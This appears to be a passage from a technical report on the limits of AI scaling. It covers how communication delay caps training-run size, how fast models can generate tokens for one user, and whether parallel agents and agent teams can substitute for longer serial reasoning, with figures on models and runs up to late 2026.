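The largest possible run could also be smaller. The calculation keeps the batch size at four million tokens and the number of layers at 100, assuming that both would grow at about the same rate and cancel out. If the useful batch size instead stays at around 17 million tokens, where it levelled off for Merrill and colleagues, while the number of layers keeps growing as it did in the Chinchilla study, the largest run would shrink to about 9 × 10^30 FLOPs. A network of the largest possible size would then have about 700 layers. Nobody has tested whether very large networks need that many. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on the best balance between depth and width, so the number of layers is as uncertain as the batch size.

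### Training runs in 2026

The largest known training run is still far below these limits. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOPs. The previous record in Epoch AI's figures was about 5 × 10^26, for xAI's Grok 4. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest, so someone may have trained a larger one. These estimates cover all stages of training, whereas the 2024 calculation covers only the first, in which a network learns from existing text.

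OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

Delay is negligible in runs of this kind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that one update of Meta's Llama took about 6.2 seconds, roughly 1,700 times the 3.6-millisecond minimum. A single matrix multiplication in a large run takes one to ten milliseconds, compared with a delay of nine microseconds.

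Utilisation is already well below the peak, though. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, it reported using 43% of its chips' peak rate with 8,192 H100s and 41% with 16,384. It kept the batch size the same, so each copy of the network had fewer tokens to work on. The drop is small but in the direction the calculation predicts. The low starting point shows how much the calculation leaves out, including chip failures and most of the work that attention, the part of a network that relates tokens to each other, requires. The calculation also assumes that a router always spreads tokens evenly among experts. Its limits are therefore better read as upper bounds for the hardware it describes. *UB-Mesh* (2025), a proposal for a new data-centre network, also describes moving data as the most expensive part of training as systems grow.

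The hardware has changed since 2024. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra on NVIDIA's NVLink72 systems, and there are plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next. Each NVLink72 system joins 72 GPUs with fast links, compared with eight in the simulation's standard machine. If the chips were H100s, the limit for these systems would lie between 2 × 10^28 FLOPs, the limit for eight-GPU machines, and 4 × 10^29 FLOPs, the limit if all the chips were linked at NVLink speed. But Blackwell chips also do arithmetic faster, which offsets part of the gain from linking more GPUs.

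Mixture-of-experts models have become common too, and their effect on the limit is less certain. Each expert sees only some of the tokens, so its matrix multiplications are smaller and need more data per operation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph make up for this in their simulation by assuming that the useful batch size grows with the square root of the number of experts, which raises the H100's limit from 2 × 10^28 to 7 × 10^28 FLOPs. They had little evidence for this assumption. They also assumed that each token goes to one expert, but many current models send it to several and have to combine the results, which takes more communication.

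### Training across several sites

A developer without enough power at one site can spread a training run over several. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. *Taming Latency and Bandwidth* (2025) describes a much smaller run, for Intellect-1, a model with ten billion weights that its developers trained on up to 112 H100s in five countries on three continents.

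Data parallelism suits distant sites best, because the copies of the model need to communicate only once per update. A signal takes about ten milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, which is 0.2% of a 6.2-second update. In a three-month run of 2 × 10^28 FLOPs with batches of four million tokens, each update would have to take about an eighth of a second, and the same trip would take 8% of that time. For a run of the largest possible size, the trip would take almost three times as long as the time available for each update.

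For now, the amount of data is the bigger problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the copies of Llama had to exchange about 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or roughly one trillion bits a second in each direction. The paper supposes that special training methods could make each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, which would reduce the rate to 13 megabytes a second, but it calls this adjustment rough. Other methods let a site keep training while gradients are in transit and apply them several updates late. Because these methods change the training procedure, the network may need more updates to learn as much, which would offset part of the time saved.

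### Whether money or power runs out first

The computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. For a wider set of models, Our World in Data reports growth of 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The next table starts from GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and shows how long growth at these rates would take to reach each limit. The costs assume the 2024 rental price of $3.50 an hour for an H100. At that price, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of 10^30 FLOPs would cost over a trillion dollars.

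| Limit | FLOPs | Multiple of Astra | Years | Cost at 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation drops, machines of eight H100s | 2 × 10^28 | 21 | 1.9–2.1 | Over $20 billion |
| Power and chip supply in 2030 | 2 × 10^29 | 210 | 3.3–3.7 | Over $200 billion |
| Utilisation drops, NVLink speed everywhere | 4 × 10^29 | 430 | 3.8–4.2 | Over $400 billion |
| Delay stops further growth | 2 × 10^31 | 21,000 | 6.2–6.8 | Over $20 trillion |

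Training would therefore reach the first limit in the second half of 2028. In its article on the 2024 paper, Epoch AI expected this to take about three years. But the gap was then 400-fold, and closing it would take about four years at the growth rates Epoch AI cited, which roughly matches the 2028 forecast.

Data centres large enough for such a run should exist by then. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. A run of 2 × 10^28 FLOPs is about 1,000 times as large as GPT-4's, so it would take the site about four and a half months. But Lee's figure is for separate runs, which don't have to communicate with each other, so a single large run would probably be slower.

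Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, the source of the table's second row, compared four constraints: power, chip production, data and delay. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOPs would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Power and chip production were the biggest obstacles to larger runs, according to the AI news site The Decoder. At the current rate of growth, training runs would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOPs in the first half of 2030, so power and chip production could slow that growth years before delay does.

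Power is likely to limit developers before money does at that point, if they are still willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on one run. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the cost of 2 × 10^29 FLOPs will fall from over $200 billion at 2024 prices to about $20 billion in 2030, or perhaps $50 billion at the utilisation Meta reported. A new site that uses a gigawatt takes about two years to build.

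Developers' willingness to spend on larger training runs depends on the results of earlier ones. The training compute of GPT models had been growing about 100-fold per generation, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOPs to continue that trend. After the large GPT-4.5 had a disappointing reception, OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller than that. It reached roughly 10^27 FLOPs only with Astra, a year later.

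The largest run that delays between chips allow is out of reach for other reasons. Even at full utilisation, it would take about 2,000 data centres like Colossus 2. Each uses close to a gigawatt, so with today's chips the run would consume more than half of the world's electricity for three months. Even after eight years of falling chip prices, it would cost more than $800 billion. The run would also need 8.8 quadrillion tokens of text or other data, while *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts the supply in 2030 at between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion.

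Developers can also train for longer. Runs have been lengthening by about 40% a year, and at that rate they would last a full year by around 2029 (90% confidence interval: 2026 to 2036). A one-year run could be 16 times as large as a three-month one before reaching either the utilisation limit or the limit set by delay. For a run of a given size, training for a year instead of three months would need only a quarter as many chips. But a developer that waits a year for a model risks finishing with outdated methods and hardware, and Epoch AI thinks longer runs are unlikely. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that longer training has supplied about a third of the growth in computation since 2018. Once runs stop lengthening, developers will have to add chips faster to keep up the fivefold growth, and will reach the limits on power and communication sooner.

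## Generating text one token at a time, 2022 to 2026

A language model answering one user generates one token at a time, because each new token depends on the tokens before it and needs its own pass through the layers. An answer of 10,000 tokens from a model with 100 layers therefore requires a million layer computations in sequence. Training involves longer sequences of computations, but a training run can process a batch of ten million tokens in each sequential step, while a single user's answer has no batch to enlarge.

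Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that newer models need more sequential steps. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate thoughts before they answer, also one token at a time.

### The speed limit for one user

With a single user, the time to generate a token depends mainly on how fast the chips can read the weights, because the arithmetic takes far less time. In a mixture-of-experts model, the chips have to read only the active weights, which are those of the experts the router picks and those that all tokens share.

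Tensor parallelism lets several chips each read part of the weights at the same time, but they have to exchange partial results before the next multiplication can start. These exchanges carry little data, so they cost mainly delay. This gives:

time per token ≥ bytes of active weights / total memory bandwidth + number of exchanges × delay per exchange

For example, suppose a model has 100 billion active weights of one byte each and runs on eight chips that can each read 8 trillion bytes per second. Reading the weights takes 1.6 milliseconds. If the model has 100 layers with two exchanges each, and an exchange takes five microseconds, the exchanges add one millisecond. The user then receives at most about 390 tokens per second.

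Adding chips shortens the time spent reading from memory but not the exchanges between chips, which take a millisecond per token. Sixteen chips would generate about 560 tokens per second and 64 about 840, but no number of chips could exceed 1,000.

That is still too generous, because exchanges take longer when more chips take part. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes that a message takes about a microsecond to get from one GPU to the next, and that the number of hops grows with the square root of the number of GPUs, N. With four exchanges per layer, the time per token is:

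4 × layers × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + bytes of weights / (N × bandwidth of one GPU)

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of weights in sixteen-bit form. On H100s the formula gives:

| GPUs | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanges (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |

The first row is hypothetical, since one H100 holds only 80 gigabytes. Using more than 26 GPUs makes the answer slower. The fastest provider using NVIDIA chips in 2024 served this model at about 150 tokens per second, within a factor of two of the calculated maximum.

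For large models, the shortest possible time per token is roughly proportional to the delay to the power 2/3 times the reading time on one GPU to the power 1/3. Halving the delay therefore makes decoding about 59% faster, while doubling memory bandwidth makes it about 26% faster. Erdil derives a rule that speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights, and cites Google's measurements from 2022 in support. The best times per token for versions of PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds.

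Newer GPUs have done little to speed up generation for a single user, according to a fuller version of Erdil's model that includes the time needed to start each operation. The model's estimated top speed for Llama 3 70B, with weights reduced to eight bits, is 105 tokens per second on the V100 (2017), 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100 (2022). This is growth of about 8% a year, slower than the recent growth in single-thread CPU performance. The H100's peak rate for sixteen-bit arithmetic is more than three times the A100's, but its estimated top speed is only 15% higher.

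### What more users share and what they don't

In the illustrative system, 100 users sharing each reading of the weights could together receive up to 39,000 tokens per second, but each would still get no more than 390.

A model stores intermediate results for all the text so far in a key-value cache. *SnowballCost* (2026) explains that users share each reading of the weights, but the chips must read each user's cache separately. Erdil works this out for Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights. After 100,000 tokens of text, one user's cache holds 36 gigabytes, and the chips read all of it for every new token. The weights take up about 244 gigabytes, so with more than about seven such users, reading the caches takes longer than reading the weights. At $2 an hour for an H100, cache reading alone costs about $6 per million tokens, however many users share the system.

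Mixture-of-experts models have a further problem when they serve many users at once. Suppose each token uses one expert in 32. With one user, the chips read about 3% of the expert weights per token. With 32 users whose tokens go to experts at random, the chips read about 64% of the weights at each step, and with 100 users about 96%. Each user then waits while the chips read experts that only other users need. A machine can run such a model very fast for one user or cheaply for many, but not both at once.

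Operators can therefore sell speed at a higher price by serving fewer users together and spreading the work over more chips. Erdil notes that without communication delays, doubling the cost per token would quadruple the speed, because eight times as many chips could finish each matrix multiplication in a quarter of the time. In practice, providers offer a smaller speedup for the price. Fast mode for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The comparison is rough because prices include profit margins.

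### Getting more than one token from each pass

A model can check several tokens in a single pass, just as it can process a whole prompt at once. Speculative decoding uses this to shorten the chain:

1. A small, fast draft model writes the next few tokens one by one, say four, and records the probability it gave each.
2. The large model runs all four through its layers in one pass, which yields the probabilities it would have given them.
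3. The software goes through the four in order. It keeps a token if the large model gave it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. Otherwise it keeps the token with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. If the draft model gave a word 50% and the large model 40%, the word survives 80% of the time.
4. At the first rejection, the software discards that token and all those after it. It draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gave a higher probability than the draft model did.
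5. The draft model continues from there.

The rule for keeping tokens makes each possible text exactly as likely as it would be from the large model alone, so the extra speed doesn't reduce quality.

If each drafted token has an 80% chance of being accepted, a draft of four yields 2.95 tokens on average. If the draft model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, each round takes as long as 1.4 ordinary passes, and decoding becomes 2.1 times as fast. Drafts of seven tokens raise the speedup to 2.3. Longer drafts reduce it, because the draft model also writes its tokens in order and the later ones are rarely accepted.

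Erdil measured survival rates of 70 to 90% for pairs of Llama models, using the probabilities that commercial providers publish with their answers. Assuming a rate of 80%, Erdil calculated that speculative decoding raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second, and its cost from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens. For Llama 3 70B, speed rises from 69 to 95 tokens per second at almost the same cost. There is some indirect evidence that providers were using such methods. In 2024, the leading provider served Llama 3 70B faster, for its price, than Erdil's model allows with ordinary decoding.

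Speculative decoding speeds up generation by checking drafts on arithmetic units that would otherwise wait for memory. An operator who already keeps those units busy by serving many users has little spare capacity for this, so the technique helps most where speed matters more than cost.

A model can also draft its own tokens, so the operator doesn't have to run a second model. Developers train extra output layers to predict one or more tokens beyond the next one, and the following pass checks these predictions. If the model predicts one extra token and is right 80% of the time, each pass yields 1.8 tokens on average.

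Diffusion language models depart further from generating one token at a time. They roughly guess all the tokens of a passage at once, then improve the guesses over several passes. If 16 passes were enough for a 256-token passage, the chain of sequential steps would be a sixteenth as long, although the chips would do far more arithmetic. Ma and Patterson consider this a good trade for hardware designers, because arithmetic capacity is the easiest thing for them to add.

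Mercury 2, a diffusion model from the start-up Inception, was the fastest model in a July 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The ranking, *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, put it at 939 tokens per second, more than twice the runner-up's 436. The most capable models on the same page were all from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mercury 2 shows that diffusion models can be fast, but not whether they could be as capable as the best conventional models.

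The other approach is to read fewer bytes per token. Mixture-of-experts models do this by using only a small share of their weights for each token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion. Smaller number formats also help. Erdil calculates that an efficient system for Llama 3 70B runs at 83 tokens per second with sixteen-bit weights, 99 with eight-bit and 122 with four-bit. Reading a quarter as many bytes makes the model only 47% faster, because the exchanges between chips still take time. The larger benefit is in cost, which falls by two thirds, from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens.

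Developers can also design models that need fewer exchanges between chips. In most models, each layer first relates tokens to each other and then processes each token separately. Google's PaLM did both at once, which can cut the exchanges per layer from four to two. Using fewer, wider layers has a similar effect, because the time per token grows in proportion to the number of layers but more slowly with their width.

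### Chips built for fast decoding

Some chips keep all the weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the chip itself, instead of fetching them from separate memory chips. The start-up Groq built chips this way, and NVIDIA now sells a version of its design as the Groq 3 LPX. According to Erdil, Groq's earlier chip could read up to 80 trillion bytes per second, 24 times as many as an H100. Yet in the 2024 data, Groq served models only two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips. This fits the rule that speed grows with the cube root of bandwidth, since the cube root of 24 is 2.9.

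SRAM takes up so much space that such chips hold few weights. Groq's earlier chip held about 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion one-byte weights needs more than 300 chips. Cerebras splits models across fewer chips by making each chip from an entire silicon wafer, which holds 44 gigabytes. A mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion one-byte weights would still need 37 wafers, since the system has to store every expert, including those it seldom uses.

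Ma and Patterson conclude that SRAM alone isn't enough, and note that both companies later had to add external memory. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), however, describes a Cerebras system that keeps the weights on the chips, with a large model's layers spread over several wafers. So the approach can work for a leading model if the operator buys enough wafers. The cost remains an open question because neither Cerebras nor OpenAI has published it for this system.

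OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would run on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. Only selected customers had access when the service began in August 2026. Hart's *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (2026) reports higher speeds for smaller models, with up to 3,431 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on Groq's service and 2,100 to 2,500 for Llama 3.3 70B on Cerebras's latest system. These are peak figures or company claims, and users may see lower speeds.

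Whole tasks speed up less than token generation does. In Cerebras's own test on GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks such as writing reports, the Ultrafast version finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard one. If it generated tokens 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's formula implies that about 12% of the original time was spent on other work. Even if token generation were instant, these tasks would then run at most 8.7 times as fast.

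Processing prompts on low-latency chips is expensive, because prompts need arithmetic more than memory bandwidth. In November 2026 Cerebras began to pair its wafers with AMD GPUs, so that the GPUs process the prompts and the wafers decode. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, reports that this yields five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed. This is a company's account of its own product, but the reasoning is sound, and Ma and Patterson describe the same split as common.

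For conventional chips, Ma and Patterson recommend work on memory and on the delay between chips:

- Stacks of flash memory could hold about ten times as much as today's high-bandwidth memory and deliver data at a similar rate. A model would then fit on fewer chips, which need fewer hops to communicate. But each read takes microseconds to begin, and flash wears out with frequent writing, so it suits weights and not the cache.
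- Placing processors directly above or below the memory would shorten the path the data takes and allow many more connections. Heat is harder to remove from such a stack, though decoding needs so little arithmetic that the processors could run slowly.
- Networks with fewer hops, and switches that add up partial results on the way, would reduce the delay of each exchange, even if they carried less data in total.

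Some designers go further and build one model's weights permanently into a chip's circuits. In the illustrative system, this would remove the 1.6 milliseconds spent reading weights but not the time spent on exchanges between chips, so the limit would rise from 390 to 1,000 tokens per second. A model small enough to fit on one chip would also avoid the exchanges and could run much faster. The investment in such a chip pays off only if the company keeps using that model for long enough.

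### Speeds in late 2026

The strongest models are far slower than the fastest ones. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* measured 103 tokens per second for Anthropic's best public model at its highest effort setting. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis recorded 39 tokens per second at maximum effort and between 37 and 71 at other times. In the next table, the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol is inferred from OpenAI's "14 times", and the fast-mode speed is that estimate multiplied by the "up to 2.5x" in OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*.

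| Model and service | Tokens per second | Time for a million tokens in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 39 | 7.1 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 5.2 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 103 | 2.7 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast mode | up to 134 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | up to 258 | 65 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 22 minutes |
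| Mercury 2 (July) | 939 | 18 minutes |

A task that needs a million tokens in sequence therefore takes most of a working day with GPT-6 Astra, not counting time spent waiting for tools. The illustrative system would need 43 minutes if reading the cache took no time, and about 50 minutes with a compact cache of 60 kilobytes per token, roughly the size Erdil gives for DeepSeek-V3.

Tasks of this length are realistic. Fable 5.2 took an average of 44.1 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis's main set of tests, which at 103 tokens per second is about 270,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra took 22.2 minutes, or about 52,000 tokens. Astra generated tokens more slowly but finished in half the time because it wrote about a fifth as many, although Fable scored higher. Reasoning in fewer tokens can shorten the wait for a result just as a faster chip can.

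Long chains also cost more than the price of their output tokens. A million output tokens from Fable 5.2 cost $40 at the standard rate, or $80 in fast mode. If an agent writes them in 500 calls of 2,000 tokens each and keeps all its earlier text, it will send about 250 million tokens of that text back to the model. At the rates Franzen lists for text already in the cache, that adds $50, and storing the new text adds another $10, bringing the total at the standard rate to about $100. Doubling the length of the chain would quadruple the $50. It would also exceed the million tokens that Fable can take in at once, so the agent would have to summarise or discard some of its earlier work.

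## Parallel attempts and teams of agents in place of longer reasoning

An operator who can't make one chain of reasoning much faster can run many chains at once. Writing a million tokens in sequence takes hours, but a hundred copies of a model can write 10,000 each in a few minutes. Whether the copies get as far as the single chain depends on the problem.

### Problems that need many steps in order

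Rule 110, a simple pattern generator, shows how serial a problem can be. It starts with a row of black and white cells. The colour of each cell in the next row depends only on the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours, so eight rules cover every combination. With enough processors, a computer can fill in a whole row at once. But nobody knows a general way to reach the thousandth row that is much faster than going row by row.

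*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) defines such problems using circuits of logic gates. A problem is parallel if the number of gates it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, and the longest chain of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of that size. All other problems are inherently serial. For an input of a million items, the logarithm is about 20 and its square about 400, so a few hundred parallel rounds could replace a million steps.

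Most computer scientists believe that some problems are inherently serial even though one processor can solve them in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Liu and colleagues assume this without proof. The main evidence comes from P-complete problems, which include Rule 110 and working out the output of a given logic circuit. A fast parallel method for any one of them would give one for every problem that a single processor can solve in polynomial time, and few theorists expect that.

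### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass takes the same number of sequential steps whether the prompt has ten tokens or 100,000. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a moderate number of gates, including gates that take a majority vote. The proof covers transformers whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to far higher precision than anyone uses. Merrill and Sabharwal expect similar limits in any other design that is as easy to run in parallel.

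That limit is proved, but researchers widely believe, and have not proved, that problems such as evaluating logic circuits lie beyond it. The theorem also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a model with 100 layers may be able to complete short chains of steps in one pass.

Running more copies of a model does not lift the limit, because a majority vote among many one-pass answers adds one more gate to a circuit whose depth is still fixed.

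Written reasoning lifts the limit that a transformer's fixed depth puts on serial computation, because each pass can start from what the previous one wrote. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T steps of written reasoning, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. In the paper's experiments, written reasoning greatly improved accuracy on serial tasks such as evaluating circuits and squaring a number repeatedly, especially for models with few layers.

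However, the chain has to be long to add much computational power. Merrill and Sabharwal show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that it adds little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but much more if the number grows in proportion to the length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the difference between ten steps and a thousand. All these theorems concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, which training may not find.

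### The serial scaling hypothesis

From these results, Liu and colleagues propose that progress on many important machine learning problems, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems, would require more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They therefore want hardware designers to work on faster sequential processors as well as more parallel ones.

The paper calls transformers "provably incapable" of solving inherently serial problems in general without written reasoning. For problems outside the parallel class, this is true by definition, but showing that any particular problem is outside it relies on the unproved assumption. The argument is even weaker for mathematics questions, because it relies on an analogy between the calculations in a school word problem and the gates in a circuit, and a typical word problem needs only a few steps.

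Liu and colleagues also point out that their arguments concern the worst case. A parallel method might handle most cases that arise in practice, or give an answer that is close enough.

Parallel hardware can also replace a serial chain by brute force. It can try every possible sequence of intermediate results at once and check all the steps in each sequence at the same time, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the chain's length. A chain of 30 steps with two possible results at each step has about a billion sequences.

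Another theorem in the paper concerns diffusion models, such as Mercury 2. If each pass stays within TC⁰, so does the whole model, even with unlimited passes. The theorem assumes that the size of the answer doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so it may not apply to a diffusion model that writes out long reasoning.

### Longer reasoning against more samples

Several experiments favour longer reasoning over parallel attempts when both use the same amount of computation. Liu and colleagues cite one in which longer chains of reasoning scored higher than majority voting on four sets of mathematics problems, with the same number of tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, additional votes stopped raising the score, while longer reasoning kept raising it until the model ran out of room for more text.

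*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on tasks that take many turns to carry out. Written reasoning improved the results substantially, while majority voting with the same number of tokens barely improved them. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes problems about connections in a graph for which it would take exponentially many short chains of reasoning to replace one long chain.

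*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports the opposite for three reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. With 16,000 tokens per question, several parallel chains of reasoning were about 22% more accurate than one chain that the researchers lengthened by prompting the model to think more.

The results differ partly because the experiments lengthened the chains in different ways. Extending a chain past the point where the model would have stopped can make its answer worse, whereas the mathematics experiment that favoured longer chains used a model trained to control how long it reasons. Extra serial steps therefore help only if the model has learned to use them.

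Parallel samples can also shorten the wait for an answer. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) finds that generating several solutions and keeping the shortest gives better accuracy for the tokens used than majority voting. If the solutions are generated in parallel at the same speed, the shortest finishes first and the operator can stop the others.

Parallel attempts help much more when someone can check the answers. Suppose an attempt takes an hour and succeeds 1% of the time. One agent that keeps trying needs 100 hours on average. With a reliable checker, a hundred agents need about 1.6 hours, a speed-up of 63, and a thousand need barely more than one hour. The speed-up cannot exceed 100, because a successful attempt still takes an hour. Without a checker, the hundred agents produce on average one right answer and 99 wrong ones, and a vote has little chance of picking out the right one.

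This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but copies of the same model often do the same thing. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code.

### Attempts that share their progress

Agents can also exchange results while they work. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared identical agents working alone with the same number working as a team and sharing notes and scores. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players have to work out the rules for themselves.

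| Agents | Games solved alone (best attempt) | Games solved as a team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

Results varied widely between games. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games. They solved one of these, LP85, in 65% of trials, while 64 agents working alone never solved it. Communication reduced progress on seven games, but by less than one level in each.

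A calculation shows why sharing can help so much. Suppose a game has eight levels and an agent has a 50% chance of passing each. If five agents play alone, the chance that at least one passes all eight is about 2%. If all five can move on as soon as one passes a level, the chance rises to 78%. Matching that without sharing would take about 380 agents. Sharing makes the team more likely to pass each level, but it still has to go through all eight in order.

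This works only if the agents can tell which results are better. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks that give less reliable feedback along the way, Park and colleagues found that a team of two did no better than two independent agents. Communication also adds overhead. On ARC-AGI-3, independent agents did better until each had used about 400,000 output tokens. After that, the teams did better, and independent agents needed 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens to match the teams' final results.

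Sharing also helped with longer projects. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours compressing a program that recognises handwritten digits. The team reduced it to 1,957 bytes at the required 99.4% accuracy, compared with 3,160 bytes for independent agents and 2,461 bytes for the best human solution.

Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mainly solve problems faster, and that their help with harder problems diminishes very quickly. LP85 is a counterexample for a team of five agents. But Park and colleagues accept that returns may diminish in larger teams. They also note that GPT-6 Astra now does well on the benchmark, so a better model achieved more than a team of weaker ones.

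### Dividing a task among agents

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested Amdahl's law directly on teams of one to five agents. They gave the teams programming jobs with 20 parts, assigned the parts in advance and varied how many depended on each other.

| Parts that can run independently | Amdahl's limit for five agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
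| 18 of 20 | 3.6 | Largest speed-up, but often below the limit |
| 10 of 20 | 1.7 | Smaller speed-up |
| 4 of 20 | 1.2 | Almost none |

The limits are approximate because they are based on the number of parts, not the time each part takes. On the most parallel jobs, teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall below the limit, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly below it. When the agents chose their own parts, they also ran into conflicts, delays from slow team members and communication overhead.

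Google's *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) covers a wider range of tasks. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, across six benchmarks and three families of models, all with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Teams did well when their way of coordinating suited the task, but unsuitable coordination made the results worse. Park and colleagues summarise the study as showing clear gains on tasks that divide into separate parts. Mieczkowski and colleagues report in a research review that teams can do worse than one agent on sequential tasks because of communication overhead and coordination errors.

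A team can even be slower than a single agent. *SquidAgent* (2026) notes that this happens in existing systems, and that a group of parallel subtasks takes as long as its slowest subtask. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination increased token use per agent again. These figures measure token use rather than time, so the fastest team may have been a different size.

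Anthropic compared work that divides easily with work that doesn't. In a search for security flaws, 45 cooperating agents found 266 using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But the cooperating agents searched more widely, and within the same parts of the code the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

Building a computer game was much harder to divide among agents. Teams of 80 agents running two older models proposed 876 and 980 changes in 12 hours but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running some newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only the Claude Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. All the teams, including that one, produced bad games.

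### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by its agents, that the speeds in these equations can grow without limit in a finite time, even from a smooth start. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once. The group reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages.

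That is 13 million tokens per agent, or about 41 per second if all 10,000 ran for the full 88 hours. At that speed, a single agent would need a century to write 130 billion tokens. It might have found the proof much sooner, because many of the 130 billion tokens probably went into dead ends and duplicated work, or it might never have found the proof.

The elapsed time doesn't reveal the serial fraction either. Let s' again be the share of the parallel run spent on serial work, and suppose the rest of the work divided perfectly among 10,000 agents:

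| s' | Serial fraction s | Time with 20,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 48 hours |
| 50% | 0.01% | 66 hours |
| 90% | 0.09% | 84 hours |

All three rows fit a run of 88 hours. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to repeat the work with a different number of agents.

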